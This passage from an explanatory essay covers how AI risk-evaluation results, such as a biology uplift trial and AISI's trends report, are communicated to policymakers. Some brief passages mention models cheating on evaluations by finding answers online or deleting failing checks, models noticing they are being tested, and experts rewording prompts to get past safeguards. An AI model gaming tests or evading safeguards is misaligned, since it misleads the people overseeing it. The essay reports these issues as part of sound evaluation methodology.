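| Numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Explicit verbal statement | 0.55 | 0.21 |

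The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen "to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research with similar results.

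The numerical and verbal statements differed in how much information they gave, as well as in format. The range showed readers how wrong the estimate might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" gave no indication of the size of the possible error. A verbal statement that was as informative as the range might have done less harm.

Most of the ranges were also much narrower than those in AI evaluations. The first experiment's range was about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. The closest case is the third experiment, where an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when the article gave the estimate followed by both ends of the range. It did fall when the article wrote "116,000 (±99,000)" or gave the range without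 a central estimate. An evaluator with a wide range should probably write the estimate and then both ends.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Without a point of comparison, readers apparently couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one. So an evaluator needs to explain what a wide range means for the decision, for example that "the new model may be barely better than the old one, or twice as good".

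These participants were members of the public, and nobody's job depended on the number, so officials may react differently. Still, the experiments don't support leaving out a range to protect the evaluator's reputation.

### How the International AI Safety Report does it

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. Its summary for policymakers describes uncertainty in ordinary words and doesn't define a likelihood scale.

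The summary is precise about measured results. AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person "about half an hour", and in one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The summary is much vaguer about the future. AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", where "likely" could mean a 55% chance on the American intelligence scale or more than 66% on the IPCC's. By 2030 it is "plausible" that progress will slow or plateau, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That covers nearly every outcome, and "plausible" doesn't help a finance ministry decide which to plan for.

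The summary handles disagreement better. On jobs, it states that "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" and explains that some expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. It adds that early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in a few occupations. A minister can learn from this what economists disagree about and which figures to watch, whereas an averaged forecast would have hidden the disagreement.

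The most consequential hedge in Bengio and colleagues' report concerns biological weapons. They write that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Elsewhere in the opening pages, the companies "could not exclude the possibility", or were "unable to confidently rule out" the risk. The last version is weaker, because a company may be fairly sure that a risk is absent but not confident enough to rule it out. All three describe the precaution accurately but don't state how likely the companies thought it was that the models could help, and readers' interpretations of "possibility" range from almost zero to a 50% chance.

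Press coverage uses such phrases loosely. The report's introduction states that "Many aspects" of AI's development "remain deeply uncertain". Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened by applying "deeply uncertain" to AI's "overall trajectory". Bengio and colleagues call the trajectory uncertain, but they add in the same sentence that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. The headline of Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated more firmly that existing safety practices "are insufficient", while the report's summary describes safeguards that are improving but have significant limitations.

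Vague words are useful because they let authors who disagree about a probability sign the same sentence, as Budescu and colleagues noted about the IPCC. But Budescu and colleagues also suspected that readers' interpretations varied more than the authors' own views, in which case the compromise adds more confusion than it removes. The AI report could follow the IPCC and print a range beside each likelihood word. The 2026 edition already includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute in its main text, so its authors have not ruled out numbers on principle.

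### When a trial finds no difference

The results of uplift studies are the hardest to put into words. If the group with AI does no better than the group without it, AI may not help, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Statisticians call the first "evidence of no effect" and the second "no evidence of an effect", and the two phrases look almost identical in a headline.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early biology study that, like most public studies of the time, tested whether AI helped people find information and plan on paper. It couldn't show whether they would succeed in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a newer study that also used only computer-based tasks, with 10 novices from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific ones.

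In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent skills with both medical and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

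Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect and many more successes, with success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate (2.15 and 2.25 times), and both ratios lie inside the interval. The trial therefore neither detected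 nor ruled out the relative effect that people expected.

The reason is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. A trial like that would miss a real doubling about two times in three. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

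n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the success rate with it. z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test like the trial's, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

- Success without AI was 5 in 76, or odds of 5 to 71, so p₁ = 0.066
- Doubling the odds gives 10 to 71, so p₂ = 0.123
- The squared sum of the z values is 6.19
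- The variance terms add up to 0.170
- The squared difference between the rates, before rounding, is 0.00333
- n = 6.19 × 0.170 / 0.00333 ≈ 316

The trial would have needed about 316 people in each group, four times as many as it had, and each of them would have spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

The main result still clearly shows that very few novices succeeded with AI's help. The Wilson formula gives a range of 2% to 13% for the AI group's success rate, far below the 27% that forecasters had expected. A policymaker can be fairly confident that a typical novice with a 2025 chatbot could not do this work, even though the size of the chatbot's contribution remains unclear.

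### Two conclusions from one dataset

Hong and colleagues also looked at secondary results, which are more favourable to AI than the main one. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. If AI made no difference, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance would be 5.9%, just above the usual 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the probability was below the limit. But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, which weakens that comparison.

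Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

The same trial therefore supports two summaries:

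| | "No significant effect" | "A modest effect is likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did more people complete all the core tasks? | Does AI raise the success rate on a typical task? |
| Estimate | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| When the researchers chose the analysis | Before the trial | After seeing how few people had succeeded |
| Main weakness | Rests on nine successes | Assumes that the tasks have enough in common to combine |

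Neither summary is false. A company that wants to release a model without restrictions would quote the first, and a campaigner for stricter controls would quote the second. The first has the better claim to be the formal result, since researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that supports the result they hoped for. But the second uses far more of the data, and Hong and colleagues got broadly similar combined estimates from several versions of their model, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on a lucky choice of model.

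"A modest effect is likely" also slightly overstates the model's result, because 85.5% is the probability of any benefit, however tiny. If the estimate follows a roughly bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the published range implies about a 68% chance that AI raised success by at least a fifth and about a 13% chance that it at least doubled success. An official responsible for biosecurity may care more about that 13% than about the central estimate. Adding "probably" would have improved the paper's abstract, which states without qualification that AI was "associated with a modest performance benefit".

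Standard scales can use different words for the same probability. A probability of 85.5% is "likely" on the IPCC scale but "very likely" on the American intelligence scale, so writers should include the number with whichever word they choose.

The researchers could have claimed evidence of no effect only if they had decided in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and then shown that the whole range lay below it. Suppose a government had said it would ignore any increase in the success rate of under 50%. The upper end of the range would then have to be below 1.5, but it was 2.62. The trial can therefore support "AI probably did not triple the success rate", but not "AI made no difference".

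The same reasoning applies to the companies that "could not rule out" dangerous help. A study with ten participants can rule out almost nothing, even if the model is harmless, so the phrase may reflect the size of the test as much as the AI. A company that uses it should also state how large an effect its tests did rule out, so that readers can distinguish a worrying result from a weak experiment.

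Several other limits should be reported near the headline. The models date from mid-2025 and the novices had only four hours of training in using AI, so newer models or more skilled users might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

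A headline conclusion that is fair to both summaries might read:

> In a trial of 153 novices in mid-2025, few people completed a demanding set of laboratory tasks with AI (4 of 77) or without it (5 of 76). AI probably helped somewhat on individual tasks, making success about 1.4 times as likely (plausibly 0.7 to 2.6 times). We have limited confidence in that estimate because few people succeeded and we chose the analysis afterwards. The trial does not show what newer models could do.

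The likelihood and the confidence level are in separate sentences, as the American directive requires, and both ends of the range are written out. If a minister's office has room for only one sentence, "Few novices finished the lab work in a 2025 trial, though AI probably helped a little" keeps the date and both findings. It leaves out the possibility of a larger effect, so the adviser who briefs the minister should be ready to give the 2.6 figure.

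## What technical detail must the report keep?

A technical record has to contain whatever specialists need to check the findings. For example, Hong and colleagues published how many people succeeded with and without AI in the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, not just "no significant effect". Specialists can tell from those counts that the trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

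### Where the standards stand

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post for ISED gives the shortest list of what a report must contain. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, covers how to run automated tests in much more detail but leaves out how to interpret the results.

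The network builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on benchmark tests, and in July it was still citing the initial draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's reporting section covers quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. The draft also suggests publishing results for each question and treats releasing transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did) as an emerging practice.

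A search for "AI" can easily miss newer American guidance, because the federal government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead, as Terrill reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. The draft is open for comments until 22 February 2027. ISED also points evaluators to a report template from CAISI, but warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

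Two other standards come from independent researchers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who ran a test, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

| What the record should state | ISED | International network | STREAM | Audit Cards |
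|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Question and context of use | Objective, fixed before testing | Threat, and the scores that would settle the question | Scope and goal |
| Task set | Content, language, date, public or private | What each benchmark measures | Number of items, format, an example | Left to guides for each kind of test |
| Model and settings | Version, temperature, prompts | Also provider, reasoning effort, safeguards | Exact version, active safeguards | Access with or without safeguards |
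| Effort to get the best performance | – | Settings tried, and why | Prompts, tools, resource limits | Auditors' time, computing power and funding |
| Scoring | Formula or grading instructions | Automated grader checked against people | Graders' qualifications and agreement | Left to guides |
| Baselines | – | Human or AI, where useful | Human, or a reason for having none | Left to guides |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval | Interval or standard error | Interval and number of runs | Left to guides |
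| Limitations | Where results may not generalise | Weaknesses of the benchmark | Gaps between test and threat, disputes over results | Limitations and assumptions |
| Conflicts of interest | Relationship with the developer | – | Affiliations of graders and question-writers | How auditors were chosen and paid |
| Outside review | – | – | Only for details withheld as sensitive | Who reviewed the methods |

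### What score would settle the question?

McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for further testing. Readers couldn't tell from the score alone that the test can support a reassuring headline but not an alarming one.

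For full marks, the evaluator must also say whether it chose the cut-off before or after running the test. An evaluator who sees a score of 62% first may find reasons to set the cut-off at 65%.

The purpose also determines how many attempts matter. ISED distinguishes between a user who asks once and someone who rewords the same question hundreds of times to get past a model's safeguards. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a user who asks once will rarely see one, but someone who tries 200 wordings has an 87% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^200), assuming each wording is an independent chance.

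### One model, several scores

Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It can reverse a conclusion, as another set of invented results from McCaslin and colleagues shows:

| How the evaluator ran the model | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard setup | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) |
| With extra software to help it work through tasks | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) |
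| With that software, more resources and the best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) |

If these scores came from the troubleshooting test, the first two would rule out expert-level skill but the third would not. An evaluator who published only the first score could mislead a minister about the risk, even though the number was true.

Too much tuning can inflate a score, because the evaluator may end up with prompts that suit only the test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final score. With 100 questions, perhaps 25 would be left, and a model that got 20 of them right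 would score 80%, with a range of 61% to 91%. Specialists need to know how the evaluator split the questions to judge both the risk of over-tuning and the width of that range.

The rule for combining repeated attempts can change the result even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each task, and makes five independent attempts at every one. All of these scores would be correct:

- 16%, if a task counts as passed when most of the five attempts succeed
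- 30%, if the score is the average over all attempts
- 83%, if one success in five is enough (1 − 0.7^5)

If a headline says "the model completed 83% of tasks", the report needs to state how the evaluator scored repeated attempts at the same task. Counting a task as completed only if every attempt succeeds may suit a hospital that needs dependable answers, while counting it if at least one attempt succeeds may suit a study of attackers who can keep trying.

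The choice of grader can also affect scores. An AI grader may favour models from its own family, so McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the evaluator compared the AI's marks with those of human experts. Changing a test's format can affect scores too. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI turned multiple-choice questions from the ProtocolQA benchmark into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but the new scores are not comparable with those from the original version.

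Even the model's name can be ambiguous. Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview got different results in AISI's simulated attack. Companies may also run the same model with different settings, or compress it to save memory, which can weaken it. Nor can an evaluator assume that removing safeguards reveals a model's full ability. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

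A specialist also needs the logs to check for problems that the average score doesn't show. A model can score well by cheating, and the network's examples include finding the answers online and deleting the checks that would have failed. The logged output may also include a remark that the model is probably being tested, in which case the model's behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

The report must also describe the human baseline in as much detail as the AI result, including who took the test and whether they answered the same questions as the model. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, the average score of 15 experts is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a model that scored five points higher would not clearly have beaten them.

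### Two kinds of accuracy

"The model got 83% right" can describe how the model performed on this benchmark or how it would likely perform on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates can be almost identical but have very different uncertainties.

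Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark contains one selection of questions out of many possible ones. In a simple case, the 95% ranges are:

Benchmark accuracy: ± 1.96 × √(w/(n × r))

Generalized accuracy: ± 1.96 × √(b/n + w/(n × r))

Here n is the number of questions, r is the number of runs, w is the model's inconsistency on individual questions, and b is how much its success rate varies between questions.

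Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It always gets 70 right, gets 26 right half the time, and always gets 4 wrong, for an average of 83%. The calculation is:

- w = 0.26 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.065
- b = 0.70 × 1² + 0.26 × 0.5² − 0.83² = 0.0761

| | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | ±5.0 points | ±1.6 points | No uncertainty |
| Accuracy on similar questions | ±7.4 points | ±5.6 points | ±5.4 points |

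Evaluators can make the first range as narrow as they like by repeating the test. After ten runs, more repeats barely narrow the second, because only more questions can reduce the uncertainty from having asked so few. If another model scored 87% over ten runs with similar ranges, it would clearly be better on these 100 questions, but might not be on the next 100. "Model B beat Model A on this benchmark" would be a sound headline, but "Model B is better at science" would have to account for the wider range.

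NIST's *New Report* notes that evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without saying which kind of accuracy they mean. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of AI models and the difficulty of test questions together. CAISI used a method that also does this to compare DeepSeek with American models. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, generalized linear mixed models often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simpler methods. They also depend on more assumptions, which the technical record should include.

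The same methods can reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. On the tables, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to another. Princeton University's researchers explain that if a system always fails on the same tasks, its owner can leave those tasks to people, but this won't work if the failures are unpredictable.

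The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, although accuracy had risen steadily. They describe the findings as preliminary, and they were recommending their own measures to NIST. Even so, an official deciding whether to let an AI system process benefit claims unsupervised has good reason to ask for results from repeated runs.

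### Who ran the test?

Two evaluators who follow the same method can deserve different levels of trust if one had three days with a public version of the model and the other had a month with its safeguards removed. If the first evaluator finds nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may have blocked the answers, or the evaluator may have run out of time.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it disclosed each kind of information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only three reports gave any details about the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned participants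 in human baselines, not the auditors.

None of the 20 stated when its findings would expire. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming the events that would make a result out of date, such as substantial further training or a change in how people use the model. Such a statement might have helped METR, whose finding about early-2025 tools people were still repeating as a general fact in July 2026.

The scores measure only how much the evaluators disclosed, and the researchers assigned them by hand. Reporting may have improved since early 2025, but few of the rules in force at the time would have led evaluators to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only two required or recommended disclosing the auditors' access and resources.

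### Checking a sentence from a system card

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent contains a claim that a policymaker could easily repeat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. STREAM's criteria show how little a specialist can check from that sentence alone:

| STREAM criterion | What the sentence provides | What a specialist would look for in the card |
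|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice causing severe biological harm | The kind of pathogen, and the skill the novice lacks |
| Scores that would settle the question | Only the word "definitive" | The score that would have counted as definitive, and when OpenAI chose it |
| Model version | The product's name | The version tested, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | Nothing | Prompts, tools and time spent |
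| Results and uncertainty | Nothing | Scores, ranges and number of runs |
| Baseline | Nothing | Scores of novices or experts on the same test |
| Interpretation | A conclusion | The tests behind it, and any disagreement about them |

A reader of the card can verify that OpenAI decided to treat the product as "High" capability, but can't tell from the sentence alone whether the evidence came from a thorough test or a superficial one.

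McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the card itself, even if a baseline missing from the card appears in the benchmark's original paper. This strict rule means readers don't have to search several documents or guess whether the company changed the test.

A version that specialists could check need not be much longer. It might read, with invented numbers: "With its safeguards off, the model scored 64% (59–69%) on a laboratory troubleshooting test. We had decided beforehand that only a score below 60% would rule out expert-level help, so we cannot rule it out."

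### Are long checklists worth the trouble?

Twenty-eight criteria are a lot to cover for every test, and few policymakers will read the answers. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other auditors use them more. Staufer and colleagues also concede that thorough reporting takes time from auditors who are already short of it, especially in small organisations. Auditors could otherwise use that time to improve their tests.

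The technical record lets specialists check the findings, and it doesn't need to be read from start to finish. A specialist who doubts a headline finding will go straight to the one or two settings that could overturn it. A minister benefits from that check without opening the document, provided that someone independent can do it and has a reason to.

Meeting the criteria also takes less work than their number suggests. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that companies would mostly describe work they had already done. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Human baselines and repeat tests under different conditions take the most work, but an evaluator who skips either can explain why and still get credit. This answers the objection fairly well for a large company releasing a major model. It is less convincing for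 a small outside team with a week of access, so ISED wants the amount of disclosure to depend on the risks of the system.

A more serious problem is that a report can meet the STREAM standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Staufer and colleagues add that outsiders may struggle to confirm that the disclosures are accurate. A regulator should therefore not treat a high STREAM score as a sign that a model is safe, though the score is useful because it means specialists can find the flaws in the evaluations.

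The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not specify which items evaluators should prioritize when money is short. Evaluators could reasonably start with facts that take one sentence each and could reverse the headline finding: the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, the number of tasks and attempts, the rule for counting a success, and who paid for the test.

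## How can one report serve both kinds of reader?

Evaluators can write a layered report, which presents the same findings at several lengths, with each shorter version referring to the next fuller one. A minister without time for the full report can read a one-page summary, and a specialist who wants to check the findings can follow the references to the full version, which records every setting and scoring rule.

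### One page, three pages, twenty-five pages

Health researchers in Canada have had a format for serving both kinds of reader since 2001. The Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, which funded research done with the people who ran the health system, required every report to follow the 1:3:25 rule: one page of main messages, then a three-page executive summary, then the findings in no more than 25 double-spaced pages. BetterEvaluation's *Reader-friendly writing* says the format suits final reports of any kind.

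The executive summary is ordered like a newspaper story, with the most interesting findings first and only a line or two about methods. Even the 25-page report is written for a "bright, educated, but not research-trained person" and covers the implications before the methods and results. Highly technical material can go into an appendix, so the technical record that specialists need is a fourth layer, which is not counted in the name 1:3:25.

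The foundation told researchers to use the page of main messages to explain what their findings meant for the reader, not just to summarize them, and added that the messages "may not even appear in the text". For example, if a study found that hip-implant patients regained mobility faster at home than in hospital, the main message would be to encourage early discharge. Researchers who skipped this step would be leaving it to someone with less insight into the work. METR reasoned the same way about the title of its graph. Researchers who weren't ready to draw conclusions were to set out the remaining questions instead of writing that "more research is needed".

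AI evaluators should be more careful with that step. Faster recovery at home supports early discharge only if patients don't also fall more often or return to hospital, and someone who reads only the main messages can't tell whether the study looked at that. A specialist can't trace the message either if it appears nowhere in the text. An evaluator can still write the top page around a decision, as the foundation wanted, as long as the full report contains the same inference and the reasons for it.

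The foundation also asked researchers to move results that didn't relate directly to the conclusions into an appendix. This makes a report easier to read, but the researchers choose which results to move, so an inconvenient one could easily end up in the appendix.

### Two findings at five lengths

The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI models. Its findings appear in several places. The UK government's press release is titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains why ministers published the report and what they are doing about AI risks. The institute's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* picks out the main results, and the full report has an executive summary before the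 main text.

Two findings appear in every version except the factsheet, which contains no test results at all:

| Version | Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Time needed to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Under 9% in 2023, around 50% in 2025 | From minutes to several hours "between model generations", roughly 40-fold |
| Factsheet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| "5 key findings" post | 9% in late 2023, 50% in 2025 | 40 times as long for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart |
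| Executive summary | Just over 10% in early 2024, 50% in 2025 | 40 times as much expert effort, between two models released six months apart |
| Main text | Under 9% in late 2023, 50% for the best models in 2025 | 10 minutes and over 7 hours for biological misuse, with two models released six months apart |

The shorter versions report the hacking result well. Every version that mentions it gives both the starting rate and the latest one, so readers can see the size of the rise. The starting rates differ slightly because the executive summary measures the rise from a few months later.

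The definition of "apprentice-level" was less consistent. The executive summary equates it with less than a year of experience, while AISI's glossary puts it at one to three years of professional work. The press release doesn't define it. It also describes an expert-level task as "requiring up to 10 years of experience", while the full report gives at least ten years. Changing the minimum to a maximum made the model's achievement sound smaller than it was.

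The shorter versions also left out that models still struggled with realistic attacks requiring success at several stages, a limit included in the same section of the main text as the hacking result. The government did warn that these were controlled tests and not an assessment of real-world risk, so the short version is accurate as long as nobody takes it to mean that AI can do half of a junior hacker's job. The limit went out of date quickly. By April 2026 a model had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which is a good reason to date such limits.

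Only the appendix explains the error bars. AISI ran each task ten times per model, worked out a success rate for each task, and calculated the standard error as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those rates and n is the number of tasks. If there were 25 tasks and s were 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, so a bar around 50% would run from 42% to 58%. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 66%. A reader who mistook the bar for a 95% interval would think the result was about twice as precise as it was.

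### The 40-fold improvement

The safeguards finding lost much more detail. In the full report, AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's protections against biological misuse and over 7 hours to get past the second's, about 42 times as long. AISI didn't name the models or the companies behind them.

The blog post kept all the main conditions, and even the warning that getting a model to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The executive summary kept the two models and the six months, but replaced biological misuse with "certain malicious request categories". The press release dropped the number of models and the type of misuse, and called the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations".

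That wording suggests that new models in general are 40 times harder to misuse than old ones, but the full report gives several reasons to doubt this. Even among recent models, the time needed for the same kind of request varied greatly between companies. Protections were often much weaker outside biology, and models that anyone can download were especially hard to protect. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The 40-fold gap may therefore reflect a difference between two companies as much as six months of progress. AISI warned that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

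The press release does state, just before the 40-fold figure, that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies, so a careful reader would not conclude that the problem was solved. But the shortened form of the figure is inaccurate, and the government had room for an accurate one. It used 38 words, while this version takes 27: "An expert needed over seven hours to get past one leading model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier."

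A shorter version can be more accurate than a longer one. The report's executive summary describes "performance in some areas" as doubling every eight months, while the press release correctly refers to the length of some hacking tasks that AI can complete.

Pointers to specific charts and sections may have helped preserve the conditions on the safeguards finding. The executive summary refers readers to a chart for nearly every number, and the blog post ends each finding with a link to the relevant section of the full report. Both kept more of the conditions than the press release, which refers only to the report as a whole. One report can't establish that the pointers were the cause, but a writer who has to look up the right chart will probably read its caption.

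### One record, two views

People wrote AISI's layers as separate texts, which could introduce differences between them. Another approach is to keep a single record and have software display it in different ways. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that does this for published AI test scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, launched the site in June 2026. It combines scores from papers, leaderboards and company announcements with information about the benchmarks and models, but runs no tests of its own.

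To decide what a record should contain, the researchers extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025, which they selected from 748 candidates. They also interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026, including engineers and staff at government bodies that run evaluations. All the policy interviewees said policymakers need clear takeaways, since they have little time to piece technical details together. The researchers found interviewees through their own networks, mostly in North America, so the interviews may have missed what officials elsewhere need.

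Each score on the site has a path that leads from a general claim down to a specific measurement. Reuel and colleagues use the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH:

| Level | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
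| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Readers need a path from a quoted score back to its source because scores reported under the same benchmark name can differ widely. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A briefing that quotes "99% on MATH" should therefore name the organisation that reported it.

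The site then calculates four signals about the evidence behind a score.

Reproducibility shows whether someone else could run the test again. The site flags a result if the record lacks the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, or the maximum length of its output. For tests of AI agents, the record also needs three more items, including the software that ran the agent.

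Completeness is the share of 28 fields that the record fills in for a benchmark, such as its purpose and known limitations:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Each s is the score for one field, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). A field with two of its four parts filled in scores 0.5.

Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which risks people associate with the benchmark. Comparability shows whether reports of the same result agree. The site flags them if:

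(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the scale) > 0.05

On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, for example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The gap of 40.9 points is about eight times the five-point threshold. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models, and a flag should prompt readers to check this. The fixed threshold is crude, though, because it ignores the number of questions in a test. With 100 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of more than five points, while with thousands of questions, a real gap of three points would go unflagged.

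Readers can view the record in two modes. Research mode lists the missing settings and shows which ones differed between reports. Summary mode, the default, puts the same information into plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also describes each benchmark under three headings: what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Correcting a score in the record changes both modes, so the site should avoid errors like the one in the expert's years of experience.

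Summary mode still leaves out an important detail, the spread of scores. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, this mode shows the median of the reported scores for a benchmark and the model's rank among its peers. Only research mode gives the number of results, their mean, a 95% confidence interval and the range. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the median of three scores would hide a spread of 14 points. Experiments with the public suggest that adding a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, so the summary could safely include one.

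### No grades

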